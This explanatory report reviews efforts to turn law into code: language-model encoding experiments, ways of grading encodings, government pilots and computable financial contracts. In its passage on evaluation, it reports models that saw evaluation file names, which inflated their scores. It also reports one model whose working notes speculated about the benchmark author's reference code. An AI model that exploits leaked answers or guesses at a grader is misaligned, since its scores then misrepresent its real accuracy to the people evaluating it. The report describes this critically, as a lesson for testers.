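Encoding by hand takes two hours a page, which is a good reason to let a language model write the first draft. Graus tested this on the Dutch environmental permit portal, whose official decision models are linked sets of decision tables. For each of 95 decision models, GPT-5.1 was given the legal text and one worked example of a different decision model, and asked to write the tables. It made five attempts at each decision model under each set of instructions, with a different example each time.

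For 58 of the models, Graus could run the official and generated versions on every combination of answers, more than 13,000 in total. The two versions gave the same result 51% of the time on average, or 53% when labels in the legal text marked who does what. The language model had substantial help in both cases, because it already had the list of questions to ask and the possible results. For the 34 models that only determine whether an application meets the requirements, agreement was about 60%, where random guessing would give 50%.

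Part of the shortfall comes from the way the test was set up. Of the other 24 official models, 17 contain a placeholder input that is always false, which nobody could predict from the law. The score also gives a bizarre combination of answers the same weight as a common one. Graus switched off the language model's step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since, so a repeat today would probably give better results.

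The typical error was a table with the right structure but the wrong conditions. One generated model, on wind turbine noise, closely resembled the official version but gave the same answer on only 30% of combinations. Another, on alarm systems, looked different because it had two steps instead of nine, but all its answers matched. A reviewer comparing diagrams could approve the first model and reject the second.

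When only the best of the five attempts is counted, 19 of the 58 models matched completely and 29 matched at least 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but someone has to identify the best attempt, which Graus could do because the official answers existed. An agency encoding a new law would have to write its own tests first.

The trial on Article 6 of the GDPR produced no score, but its reviewers described the mistakes in detail. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* reports that the ChatGPT-5 version included the rule that people must be able to withdraw consent, but left out the rule that a written request for consent must be in clear language and distinct from other matters. It also listed compliance with the GDPR's general principles as a condition of processing data for a contract. That duty applies to all processing, so listing it under one ground could suggest that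 the others are exempt. The law also allows processing before a contract exists if the person concerned has asked for it, but one of the model's paraphrases left out the need for a request.

None of these mistakes would stop the program from running, and most would look reasonable to someone who did not know the regulation well. The related provisions the model took into account also varied from run to run. It reliably found the ones that mention consent prominently, but missed two that use explicit consent for other purposes, namely data transfers abroad and automated decisions.

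*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) reports a score of 89.4%, but for an easier task. A language model turned the data breach laws of 13 American states into Python. The 21 tests for each provision check whether the model has labelled the provision's parts correctly, for example as a duty or a permission, and has linked the provision to the right exceptions. Maryland, for example, lets a company delay telling customers about a breach if a law enforcement agency determines that the notice would impede a criminal investigation. The Python version records that this is a permission and stores the condition in the statute's own words. This helps a software team find its obligations, but the code cannot work out whether a given company may delay, so the score is weak evidence of how often such a program would decide a case correctly.

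### Korean firms and the law on a given date

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) used a harder kind of rule and an unusual answer key. South Korea gives tax, finance and procurement benefits to small and medium enterprises. A firm's status depends mainly on whether its average revenue over three years stays within a ceiling that varies by industry. A firm that outgrows the ceiling normally keeps its status for three more years. When new ceilings took effect in 2015, a transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A coder could easily miss this provision because it is in the addenda to an amending decree rather than the main text of the law.

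Listed Korean companies must state in each annual report whether they are small or medium enterprises. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements, from 1,677 firms over nine years, and compared them with coded rules. Bae's hand-written rule agreed with 89.1% of them. When the rule left out the transitional provision and a related limit on the extra three years, agreement for 2015 to 2017 fell from about 90% to between 83% and 86%.

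Bae then asked four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, to write the rule as a Python function. The models received different selections of the law. For Gemini, the main model in the study, the results were:

| Legal text supplied | Agreement with Bae's rule | Agreement with the firms' statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Current law only | 94.5% | 86.3% |
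| Main provisions in force on the date | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |

Judged by the middle column, a model with the right text almost solves the problem. The right-hand column shows a smaller gain, from 86.6% to 89.0%. Some of this difference is inevitable, because even a perfect copy of Bae's rule would score only 89.1% against the statements. But Bae also found that the extra text raised scores in the middle column most in cases where the firms disagreed with Bae's rule. Part of the apparent gain in accuracy was therefore closer imitation of one person's reading, including where that reading may be wrong.

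The averages are high in large part because many cases are easy. Only about 12% of the statements come from firms within a fifth of their revenue ceiling, and the model given no legal text still reached 86.6%. The right text can matter far more in difficult cases. For firms that the transitional provision protected in 2015, functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with 93.5% of the statements when Bae's selection of provisions included that provision, and with 34.8% when the model had only the main provisions. But in the comparison Bae had planned in advance, the fuller selection was not consistently better across the four models.

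One function gave the right results by applying the wrong rule. It was based on the current law, without the transitional provision, but the facts supplied with each case included whether the firm had qualified before 2015. The function used that fact to grant the ordinary three-year extension. This gives the same answers as the transitional provision until the 2017 reports and can differ from then on, so the function would have passed a test set that ended in 2017.

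### Older tests on American benefits

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises experiments that researchers at Georgetown University ran in 2024 and early 2025. The experiments covered seven states' rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers used GPT-4o and the free chatbots of the time, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

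In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of eligibility rules from memory. It got every answer right on citizenship and work requirements, which vary little between states, and every answer wrong on income and asset limits, which are numbers that change. Giving it the official policy documents largely fixed this. In another experiment, it used a policy excerpt to write code that decides eligibility. A simple request produced incorrect results, and detailed instructions produced partly correct ones. When it worked in stages, from a summary to structured English to code, mistakes carried over from one stage to the next and the final program did not run.

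Newer models recall figures much more accurately, at least well-known ones. As a side test, Bae had Gemini 3.8 Flash write functions for US federal income tax and ran them on 2,000 invented returns. Without any legal text, the functions came within a dollar of an established calculator's result on 97% of returns. GPT-OSS 120B, which could not recall the amounts, came within 1% of the right tax on only 47% of returns, and on 57% when given the relevant law. Federal tax rates are among the most widely published numbers in American law, so models may not recall an obscure state asset limit as accurately.

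Giving a model only part of a statute can make its code less accurate than giving it no text at all. Bae's statute file lacked the section on the alternative minimum tax, a second calculation that raises the bill for some taxpayers. On the 84 returns where this tax was due, functions that Gemini wrote from the file were right 46% of the time, compared with 97% for those it wrote from memory. Gemini apparently treated the file as the complete law.

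### What to compare an encoding with

Because a statute does not come with a list of correct answers, researchers have mostly graded encodings using expert review, test cases, existing calculators or records of what people did.

Expert review can begin as soon as the code exists, and it is the method most likely to catch a subtle change of meaning. In the GDPR trial, a paraphrase lost a condition, and no other method would have detected this without a test written specifically for it. But experts also overlook errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an exercise in which an old version of ChatGPT-4 translated only four legal statements into code. The author, who judged the results alone, did not notice three of the failures until writing the paper.

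Experts can also be wrong about the law, or at least disagree. The GDPR allows processing to protect someone's "vital interests". The reviewers criticised ChatGPT-5 for limiting this to life and physical integrity, and suggested that private property might count. Yet recital 46, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person. The model had instructions to consult the recitals and may well have taken its wording from there. At least one of the listed errors may therefore be a defensible reading, which a score based on the reviewers' opinion would have counted as a failure.

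Test cases show what a program does, regardless of how its code looks. They revealed errors in wind turbine tables that had looked right. But they depend on the tester's reading of the law. Official tests are better than home-made ones, and some human-built tax programs do very well on them. Bae mentions a French income-tax program that passed all 476 usable 2018 cases from the tax administration's private tests, which were written by lawyers. Even these tests can only confirm that the program follows the administration's interpretation of the law.

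Testers also have to keep language models from seeing the answers. Bae discarded a first round of results because the models had worked inside the project folder, and the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, Gemini named the correct revenue ceiling every time without being given any law, compared with 60% of the time once Bae moved it to an isolated folder. In a later test on German hospital rules, a model's working notes included speculation about the "benchmark author's reference code". A model that tries to guess what the grader wrote may score well for reasons unrelated to the law.

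A tax calculator can check a program's answers to thousands of invented cases in minutes. In *Law And Order* (2026), seven language models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, turned US tax forms and instructions into programs. The method repairs the programs by comparing their results with those of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, and then grades them on 51 returns from a separate collection. Using separate returns for grading is good practice because a program repaired until it agrees with one calculator will naturally score well against that calculator.

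This approach works only where someone has already encoded the law, and it inherits that person's mistakes and shortcuts. Bae's tax test used TAXSIM, a calculator from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. For some high earners, the law used to reduce an allowance in steps, one for every $2,500 of extra income, but TAXSIM reduces it smoothly. Gemini's functions followed the steps in the statute, so their results differed from TAXSIM's by $2 to $52 and they lost marks even though they were correct. Calculator tests also often cover only one tax year, so they cannot show whether a program would choose the right law for another year. In Bae's test, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on about half of the returns.

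Of these methods, only the use of records of real decisions or statements takes its answers from people who had no part in encoding the law or preparing the test. Such records can also provide evidence on an open legal question. The Korean transitional provision says that firms it protects do not get the ordinary three-year extension, but it does not say whether they can have one after the protection ends. No court or ministry has decided the point. The two readings give different results for 189 of the firms' statements, and 130 of these fit Bae's view that the firms get no extension. Firms lose benefits when they give up their status, so a firm that reports doing so has probably thought about the rule first. Nearly all the firms whose statements fit the other reading had only repeated the sentence from their earlier reports.

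Still, the statements are the firms' own opinions, and auditors do not check them. An early version of the software that extracted them from the reports also got about 2% wrong, and correcting these errors turned a close split on the disputed provision into the clear lean towards Bae's reading. Records may also reflect facts that the program never received. In a sample of the cases where Bae's rule and the firms disagreed, about a third seemed to involve ownership rules that Bae had left out for lack of data.

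Agreement with recorded outcomes can be a poor measure of accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. German hospitals may perform certain procedures only if they expect to do enough of them, and health insurers can challenge a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Bae compared a rule based on the official thresholds with 7,845 outcomes and found that it agreed with at most 90%. A program that approved every hospital would have agreed with 92% but missed every refusal, whereas the threshold rule identified at least 85% of them. Most of the remaining disagreement came from whether an insurer's doubts were justified, which neither program could assess.

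Records of past decisions show how people applied the law, and they may have applied it wrongly. A program that matched the decisions of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised hundreds of thousands of mistaken welfare debts, would have scored very well against the government's files. When the code and the records differ, a lawyer has to review the case to determine which is wrong.

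## What government pilots have delivered

Governments have produced many prototypes of coded law, a few services the public can use, and some new drafting routines. They have published very little about how often the results are right or how much time the projects save. Most projects coded law already in force, although the movement began with the hope of coding law before enactment.

### New Zealand

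The three-week experiment in 2018 used the Rates Rebate Act, a 1973 law that takes up to $620 a year off the local property tax of homeowners on low incomes. Too few people claimed the rebate, and the New Zealand Government thought the procedure was out of proportion to the sum involved. The team wrote its statutory text, structured English and code side by side, and concluded that "we ensured they were in alignment".

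The formula it published for the amount of the rebate suggests otherwise. In the draft text, which simplifies the real calculation, it reads:

subsidy = income − base-rate / number of dependants × 10% × payment made

The base rate is $15,000 and the payment made is the year's property tax. The Python code groups the same terms differently:

subsidy = (income − base-rate) / (number of dependants × 10% × payment made)

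For a household with an income of $25,000, two dependants and a tax bill of $2,000, the code returns $25, while the text, read by the usual order of operations, gives minus $1,475,000. Both versions give richer households more, which is the opposite of the policy. The programmer also made the code treat a household with no dependants as having one, to avoid dividing by zero, but the text does not provide for this.

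The model was deliberately simple, and nobody was going to use it to pay rebates. But drafters, rules analysts and a developer worked on it in the same room, and their text and code still differed in a one-line formula. One worked example would have exposed the problem, so co-drafting needs test cases as much as later encoding does.

A second team redesigned part of the holiday-pay act. It did not publish its text or code, because the redesign was speculative.

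After the experiment, New Zealand mostly coded existing law. The Service Innovation Lab, the government team that hosted the experiment, lists among its coded rules eleven benefits and entitlements under the Social Security Act, the state pension, family tax credits and paid parental leave. It also coded the formula that determines whether a citizenship applicant has spent enough days in the country, and two parts of the accident compensation scheme. For the citizenship and accident rules, it used OpenFisca, an open-source rules engine from France.

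By about 2020, three public services used the Lab's coded rules, including SmartStart, a website that helps new parents find out what financial support they can get. The Lab admitted that the code behind SmartStart had become another separate version of the rules, which was the problem the Lab had set out to solve.

Two agencies also tried the drafting method. The Accident Compensation Corporation held a workshop over several weeks on its eligibility criteria and judged the approach valuable, though it had no mandate to rewrite the criteria. The Ministry for Primary Industries explored the method for new food safety law, which was closer to the original idea, but the Lab describes only the plan.

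### Australia

New South Wales runs one of the longer-lived services, the Community gaming check, which tells people whether a community gaming activity or trade promotion needs permission. Users answer questions on a web form, and the site applies the Community Gaming Act 2018 and the Community Gaming Regulation 2020. GovCMS's *Introducing Rules as Code* cited it in June 2025 as an example already in use. The subject suits this approach because most of the questions can be answered with yes, no or a number, and a wrong answer is unlikely to do serious harm. The service's survival is a good sign, but it isn't evidence that organisers now break the rules less often.

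GovCMS, the Australian government's shared platform for websites, ran a much broader trial. By June 2025 it had completed 14 projects with 12 agencies in 12 months. GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)* reports a final count of 16 prototypes with 13 agencies over 18 months. The prototypes included entitlement calculators, eligibility checkers and tools that help people check their own compliance.

Each team chose a set of rules, wrote them out in plain English, and mapped the steps a user would follow. It then turned those steps into questions and structured English, coded the rules in OpenFisca, and built a web form in Drupal, the software that runs GovCMS sites. This is a sensible way to get a prototype quickly, but the coder works from text that has been paraphrased more than once. The Australian method has several such handovers, and conditions went missing at a single one in the American bankruptcy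 experiment.

After the free trial, agencies could pay to build their own prototype with the firm Salsa Digital. GovCMS has since made coded rules a production feature of its platform, so an agency can connect its existing website to the rules and update them without rebuilding the web pages. This is progress from 2018, when a borrowed developer wrote everything by hand. But availability is a limited measure of success, and GovCMS counts agencies, prototypes and months but not how many answers are correct.

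The legal status of these answers is also not entirely clear. In 2025 GovCMS described the code as sitting alongside the law without replacing it. It now promises that people will get "the same authoritative answer" wherever they ask, which it can deliver only if the code represents the law accurately.

### Jersey and Canada

Jersey's project is unusual because the legislative drafting office runs it and concentrates on new law. The project obtained its funding in 2022 and started work in 2023. It uses a light form of co-drafting, in which the coded version can be as simple as the English text rearranged so that a computer can follow each "if", "and", "or" and "not". The office would publish the coded version with the legislation, but only as explanatory material, and other bodies could build more detailed versions from it.

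CRLP deliberately leaves out case law and the general principles that statutes take for granted. If an act makes it an offence to damage a fence, the coded version will show what counts as the offence, but not that a small child cannot commit an offence or that a person who acted under threat may have a defence. Staying this close to the text reduces the risk that a court will disagree with the code. It also means that neither people nor machines should use the code alone to decide whether a particular person is guilty.

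Canadian officials have used the block-based tool Blawx, and CRLP credits them with particular progress. Legislative drafters took part, as in Jersey. A December 2024 article in *The Loophole* compared Blawx with AI.

### Denmark and France

Since July 2018, Danish ministries have had to assess whether each new bill is "digital-ready". The test has seven principles, including clear rules, consistent concepts across authorities and scope for automated processing. For example, if a benefits act defines income in the same way as the tax register, a computer can fetch the figure and no official has to ask for it. The result is still an ordinary statute, not code, and each authority has to write its own software.

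CRLP notes that the EU's related idea of digital-ready policymaking ranges from avoiding problems in laws that agencies were going to automate anyway to designing all law for automation as far as possible. The modest version is cheap and hard to object to, but the ambitious one would pressure drafters to replace standards with fixed criteria, even where the policy doesn't call for them.

French government economists began OpenFisca in 2011 as a tool to simulate changes to taxes and benefits. It later ran a public website where people could estimate their entitlements. New Zealand and Australia both adopted OpenFisca.

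Some of the better evidence that encoding law a second time is worthwhile also comes from France. When Merigoux and colleagues encoded the country's family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation. The French income-tax program that Bae mentions also did well on the tax administration's own tests. Both results concern complicated calculations that the state had already automated, so the researchers had something to compare their work with.

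### Germany's "Law as Code" programme

Germany has the newest large programme. The Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (BMDS), created in 2025, took over several efforts, previously spread across the government, to improve legislation. Schmid (2025), the official who works on Law as Code there, lists four. The most relevant are the *Digitalcheck*, which resembles the Danish assessment, and a new centre for legislative drafting. The centre opened in early 2026 and offers officials tools and training. According to Behörden Spiegel (2026), it builds on Digitalcheck work that began in 2023.

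Schmid argues that legal rules are essentially models of processes or decisions, which coders now have to reverse-engineer from the finished text. He calls the resulting errors and losses a "translation gap". In later slides he goes further, describing rules as "basically algorithms". This description fits a depreciation allowance much better than a standard such as reasonableness.

The idea has political backing in Germany. The cabinet adopted BMDS's *Modernisierungsagenda* (2025) on 1 October 2025, and federal and state leaders agreed a joint plan, Bund und Länder's *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, that December. Both mention Law as Code and Rulemapping, a method for doing it. Under the joint plan, measures may not burden current or future budgets, which could make it hard for states to pay for much encoding.

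Law as Code is a special task within the part of BMDS that deals with cutting bureaucracy and improving law-making. Its role is to steer and coordinate. It supports pilot projects and is the point of contact for other ministries, the states and outside bodies.

#### How Rulemapping works

Stephan Breidenbach, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, devised the first rule maps more than 20 years ago to show students how to apply a statute. A rule map is a tree with the legal question at the top and the conditions, their sub-conditions and any exceptions below it. Connectors show whether all, at least one, or exactly one of the conditions in a group must hold. Each box gives the number of the provision it comes from.

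SPRIND's *Drag-and-Drop Law* gives the example of planning permission on land where a protected sand lizard lives. Much simplified, the map might look like this:

```
The office may grant permission if ALL of these hold:
  - the plans comply with the building rules
  - AT LEAST ONE of these holds:
      - no protected animal lives on the site
      - an exception applies (for example, for a wind turbine)
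```

If a lizard lives on the site and no exception applies, permission is impossible and the official can skip the remaining checks, of which there may be hundreds. People read the tree as a diagram, and computers read it as an XML file. Users build it by dragging boxes into place, so lawyers don't need to know a programming language. The tree uses essentially the same and/or logic that Waddington applied to registering a company, and the improvement is mainly that more people can write and check it.

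The method also works on law that has not yet been written. In a 2024 demonstration, Breidenbach started with a rule map for a special tax depreciation allowance, including its calculations. The software generated the form tax officials would use to handle a claim, and opened a file for each case. He turned to the wording of the statute only after testing the rule.

This reverses the usual order. It appeals to drafters for the same reason co-drafting does, and officials would also have working software on the day the law takes effect. But someone then has to translate the map into prose, and under the German plans the prose is the binding version. The translation gap that Schmid complains about would therefore remain, but in the opposite direction. Breidenbach's slides also describe the result as fully automated, although the form includes boxes for an official to tick after checking the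 taxpayer's documents.

The Rulemapping Group, which sells the method, added language models in late 2023. The models handle unstructured material, such as an applicant's documents, while the map determines which questions need an answer. Till Behnke, one of the company's managing directors, calls this the only way in the world to get the correct answer from AI without hallucination. That can't be right as stated, because even if the map stops a model from inventing a legal condition, the model can still misread a site plan and report that there are no lizards.

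The group's record so far is mostly in handling large numbers of similar disputes. Its software helped process and file hundreds of thousands of lawsuits in mass proceedings such as those over the diesel emissions scandal. It also supports a certified body that settles complaints about social media platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, where lawyers receive a proposed decision with the map beside it. This considerable experience with volume is weaker evidence that the maps are accurate.

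SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is also an interested party. It invested in the group in April 2025 as part of a €12 million funding round, and it wants Rulemapping to become an international standard. It lists reduced discretion among the method's benefits, since every case goes through the same fixed rules. The German programme, by contrast, promises that people will still decide cases that involve discretion. A rule map could be used either way, depending on whether its author ends a branch with a number or with a question for an official.

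#### The software tender

In June 2026 the ministry invited bids for software to support Law as Code in drafting. The notice, BMDS's *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (2026), sets a ceiling of €4 million over 48 months, with up to two extensions of six months each. Up to three suppliers can share the agreement. They would provide licences and support, with training and "legal engineering" (turning provisions into models) as additional or optional services.

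The software must be able to run on the federal government's own infrastructure, and each bidder must show at least three comparable projects, including a recent one for a public body. Price counts for 40% of the marks and quality for 60%, with quality covering the software, support, training, legal engineering and key staff. Accuracy of encoding is not a separate criterion, though the detailed software requirements may cover it.

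The tender does not specify Rulemapping. According to Schmid's later slides, the plan is to give federal ministries the Rulemapping editor first, but also to examine alternatives, including AI agents. The government is spending €4 million over four years, possibly split among three suppliers, on a drafting tool and some help with it, not on encoding the federal statute book.

#### Thuringia and the three-year test

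A pilot in Thuringia has come closest to real decisions. Since October 2025, the ReBasE project has examined whether coded decision rules combined with AI can speed up building permits. *Gesetze als Programmcode* (Hesse, 2026) reports that, according to the ministry, the pilot has successfully checked several dozen applications. It draws on experience from two rural districts, Greiz and Saalfeld-Rudolstadt.

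"Successfully checked" could mean that the program reached the same decision as an official, or only that it ran to the end. Even if the decisions matched, several dozen cases are too few to establish that a system is reliable. A program that gets 6% of applications wrong would still get 50 in a row right about one time in twenty. The results also depend on which applications the districts chose, since a garage is easier to check than a wind farm.

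The digital ministers of the federal and state governments have approved a larger test, which BMDS and Thuringia designed. It should start in early 2027 and last three years, with federal, state and local authorities taking part. The plan includes a shared online workspace for modelling and publishing rules, a central office to coordinate the work and evaluate the results, and training for officials. Each state may propose its own uses and should be able to reuse what the others produce. Coded rules would exist alongside the legal text, and software would decide only cases that the law settles clearly.

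Austria is at an earlier stage. A motion in the Austrian Parliament calls for the government to build on a proof of concept for administrative procedures that ran from 2022 to 2024, and to use open-source software and open standards for the coded version.

### How the projects compare

The projects that produced code, or tried to, differ most in the stage at which they coded the law and in what they have reported:

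| Project | Law coded | Tool | Stage of the law | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2018 experiment | Property tax rebates, holiday pay | Diagrams and Python | New wording for existing acts | Lessons for drafting |
| New Zealand, later services | Mostly benefits and tax credits | OpenFisca | In force | Use in three services |
| New South Wales | Community gaming | Web form | In force | A checker still in use in 2025 |
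| GovCMS | Entitlements, eligibility, compliance | OpenFisca and Drupal | Mostly in force | 16 prototypes |
| Jersey | New legislation | Logical mark-up | Draft | A method, with explanatory status |
| France | Family benefits, income tax | Catala and others | In force | A bug found, 476 tests passed |
| Thuringia | Building permits | Coded decision rules and AI | In force | Several dozen applications checked |

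Most pilots deal with benefits, tax or permits. The exceptions are mostly plans, such as the food safety law in New Zealand, or small calculations, such as the number of days an applicant for citizenship has spent in the country. Tax and benefits are common largely because, as CRLP explains, registers already hold many of the facts needed. Building permits are harder, because an official has to get the facts from drawings and site visits. This difficulty is presumably why Thuringia added AI, and it makes the pilot more informative than another benefits calculator would be.

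There is little evidence about coding law while it is being drafted. The New Zealand team rewrote old acts as an exercise, Breidenbach gave a demonstration, and Jersey has kept to the logical outline. CRLP cites an April 2025 report to the G7 in which several leading figures in the movement were still asking, seven years after the Wellington experiment, for pilots that bring coding into drafting from the outset. The shortage of pilots doesn't show that co-drafting fails, since legislative timetables are tight and an agency can code an existing act without anyone's permission. But the claim that co-drafting prevents errors rests mainly on the experience of people who took part, and one of their examples contains an error.

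No project in the table reports an error rate for decisions on real cases or a measured saving in time or money. Prototypes cannot easily provide either figure because they are not used to decide real cases. Agencies rarely learn whether a public checker's answer was right, because the user leaves after receiving it. The French results come closest, but they compare one set of calculations with another.

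The German test could do better because its authorities will handle real applications. Officials could decide a sample of them without seeing the program's results, and a lawyer could then review every case where the official and the program disagreed. The evaluators would also need to separate the effect of coded law from that of ordinary digital files. Behnke says a wind turbine takes four years to approve on average, partly because up to 24 authorities work through paper files one after another. Letting them all open the same electronic file at once might save many months without any coded law.

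## Contracts that computers can read and perform

Companies have gone further with coded rules than governments have, partly because they can change the rules to suit the computer. If two firms find a contract term hard to encode, they can agree on a different one. Financial firms were encoding contracts years before the rules-as-code movement began. *Computable Contracts* (Surden, 2012) points out that firms routinely record equity options (rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price until a fixed date) as data for computers to process, not as documents in ordinary language.

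Inari's *Computable contracts (Surden, 2012)* quotes Surden's view that assessing a contract means understanding what the parties promised and then comparing the promise with what happened. The parties handle the first part by stating the terms as data. For the second, they agree in advance which facts the computer will receive and how it will compare them with the terms. For instance, they might agree that an option holder's notice is valid if the exchange's clock stamped it before the expiry time, so the computer only has to compare two times. In an abstract that Adams Drafting's *Computable Contracts?* reproduces, Surden claims only a "prima facie" assessment, so a court could still reach a different result.

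### A late-delivery clause

Suppose a factory orders a machine for £200,000, due on 1 March. For each full day of delay, the seller owes 0.5% of the price, up to a maximum of 10%:

compensation = price × min(0.10, 0.005 × days late)

If the machine arrives on 13 March, it is 12 days late and the seller owes 6%, or £12,000. If it arrives on 31 March, the formula gives 15%, or £30,000, but the cap reduces this to £20,000.

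This becomes a *computable term* once the parties also agree what counts as delivery and who records it. They might choose the first scan at the buyer's warehouse. Any computer with the price, the due date and the scan will then produce the same figure, but a person still has to pay it.

A *smart contract* is a program that makes the payment too. It usually runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that no single party can rewrite it. Here the seller would deposit £20,000 with the program at the start. A data feed, known as an oracle, would report the scan, and on 13 March the program would send £12,000 to the buyer and return £8,000 to the seller. The buyer wouldn't have to send an invoice or threaten to sue, but the seller could not use the £20,000 for months, and the program would pay out even if the scan were false. A smart contract doesn't have to be a legal contract.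 In a 2018 trial, for example, British regulators and banks wrote a mortgage-lending rule as a smart contract and tested it on invented data.

A *smart legal contract* is a legally binding agreement in which code defines or performs at least some of the obligations. It often pairs the code with ordinary text. For example, the code might use a delivery scan to calculate what a seller owes for delivering a machine late, while the text says that the seller owes nothing for delay the buyer caused. If the machine reached the gate on 11 March but the warehouse was closed for two days, the seller might owe £12,000 based on the scan but only £10,000 under the text. The parties could have the program pay the £10,000 at once and hold the other £2,000 until somebody decides who was at fault.

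### Terms that are hard to convert

Arithmetic and dates convert easily, but even a numerical term can depend on a judgement about its inputs:

| Term | Coded test | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Interest at 6% a year, paid monthly | Balance × 0.06 ÷ 12 | Almost nothing |
| Compensation for late delivery | 0.5% per day, with a cap | Who caused the delay |
| Debt of no more than 3.25 times annual earnings | Debt ÷ earnings ≤ 3.25 | Which costs reduce earnings |
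| "Reasonable efforts" to find a buyer | A question for a person | Almost everything |
| No "material adverse change" | A question, or a substitute such as a 20% fall in sales | Whether the change is serious and likely to last |

The third row is a common loan covenant, a promise about the borrower's finances that lets the lender act if the borrower breaks it. A borrower with £35 million of debt and £10 million of earnings has a ratio of 3.5 and is in breach. But suppose the borrower spent £1 million closing a factory, and the contract excludes "exceptional" costs from the calculation. If the closure counts as exceptional, earnings are £11 million, the ratio is 3.18 and there is no breach. The program does the division correctly either way, but the result depends on how the accountant classified the closure.

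A material adverse change clause, which typically lets a lender refuse or recall money if the borrower's business seriously deteriorates, is much harder to encode. Testing for a 20% fall in quarterly sales would be a poor substitute. A toy company would fail the test every spring, after the Christmas quarter, while a drug company that had just lost its only licence might pass for months. Comparing each quarter with the same one a year earlier would correct for the toy company's seasonal sales, but the drug company could still pass. As Surden recognised, parties often leave such terms vague on purpose because they cannot list in advance everything that might go wrong.

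A lender and a borrower may still choose a crude test because it is quick and predictable. The law students in the American bankruptcy experiment, however, had no authority to change the standard when they replaced "undue hardship" with the poverty line.

### The British reporting pilots

The largest practical projects concern financial contracts and the reports banks must make about them. In 2018, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England ran a six-month pilot with six banks to test whether regulators could publish reporting rules as code. The plan left open the possibility that code would replace the ordinary text of the rules.

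In the pilot, specialists and engineers coded two rules in JavaScript and sent them to the banks as smart contracts on a shared ledger. The first allows no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages to exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income. The second requires a bank's core capital to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The code ran on invented data that the banks supplied in a standard format, and only the result of each check went to the regulator.

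The prototype worked, but encoding was difficult even for rules this simple. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* concludes that even rules meant to be unambiguous need rewording before anyone can convert them into code efficiently. Many instructions lack the detail needed to code them, so a person has to make further assumptions. At present each bank makes those assumptions and is responsible for them. If a central body wrote the code, somebody would have to decide who is liable for mistakes in it.

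A second phase, with seven banks, studied the costs. According to the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, a large lender spent about £1.15 million a year on staff for mortgage reporting. About 15% of this went on interpreting the rules. Around two-thirds went on preparing data and producing reports, largely because the data sit in several old systems under different names. Publishing the rules as code would do little to reduce the biggest costs unless the banks also standardised their data.

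The team modelled a full system in which regulators write the code, banks supply standardised data and a new central body produces the reports. A large lender's annual cost would fall from £1.14 million to £760,000, but its share of the central body would cost £361,000 a year, reducing the saving to about 2%. After ten years the lender would still be £457,000 worse off because of set-up costs.

Other assumptions gave better results. If the project reused existing standards, the lender would recover its investment by the third year and be £3.6 million better off after ten. But this scenario raises the annual saving by £360,000, almost exactly the lender's share of the central body's running costs, even though it assumes that the project still needs some central mechanism to generate reports, which someone would have to pay for. If the system were extended to two more types of report, with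 costs and benefits similar to those for mortgages, it would pay off by year seven. The team did not estimate the regulators' costs in any scenario.

The case for going ahead was weak, and the regulators did not do so. An independent review by PA Consulting, which the FCA summarised with the regulators' response, advised them to wait for better coding tools and first build a dictionary that precisely defines the terms in their rulebooks. The Bank of England's *Transforming data collection*, which describes a later joint programme, still mentioned "potentially rewriting our instructions as code". By February 2026, official plans had become more modest. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *DP1/26* (2026) counts more than 400 reporting templates for banks and suggests gradual reform, mainly by deleting some templates and clarifying instructions. It also raises data dictionaries again as something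 to consider.

### The Common Domain Model

Coded reporting rules have done better in derivatives, where the industry wrote the code itself. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Traditionally, each party to a trade keeps its own record in its own format. The Common Domain Model (CDM) gives both parties a single open-source format for the product, the trade and later events such as a payment or an early termination. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, developed it with two other financial associations and an open-source software foundation.

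The second British phase tested an early version of the CDM by using it to describe four data items for two derivatives reports. Derivatives were more promising than mortgages because widely used data standards already existed, and the four firms surveyed spent an average of £7.1 million a year on derivatives reporting, about six times the figure for mortgages. The firms also reported to seven jurisdictions on average, so they could reuse the same work.

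ISDA launched its own system in late 2022 under the same name as the British pilots, Digital Regulatory Reporting. As ISDA (2023) explains, an industry committee agrees on an interpretation of each reporting rule, and programmers turn it into free, open code. A bank converts its trade records into the CDM format and runs the code on them. The code produces and checks a report, which the bank's software sends to a trade repository, a central database that regulators can consult. By late 2025 the system covered derivatives rules in eight jurisdictions.

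In a study with the consultancy Capgemini, ISDA (2025) interviewed firms about the system. Four firms, including JP Morgan and BNP Paribas, were using it, and 15 more were running trials. Implementation took 12 to 21 months, but adding another jurisdiction usually took less than three. One firm reused 92% of its existing code when Canada's rules changed. Some firms reported savings of up to 50%. Natixis CIB adopted the system in April 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA’s Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution* (2026).

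These figures are encouraging, but they come from early adopters in a study by the system's own promoter, and "up to 50%" is a maximum rather than an average. The study also reports that repositories acknowledged 98.2% of one bank's submissions under new EU rules and all of another's in Singapore. These acknowledgements show that the reports were in an acceptable form, but a repository can acknowledge a report that contains the wrong price.

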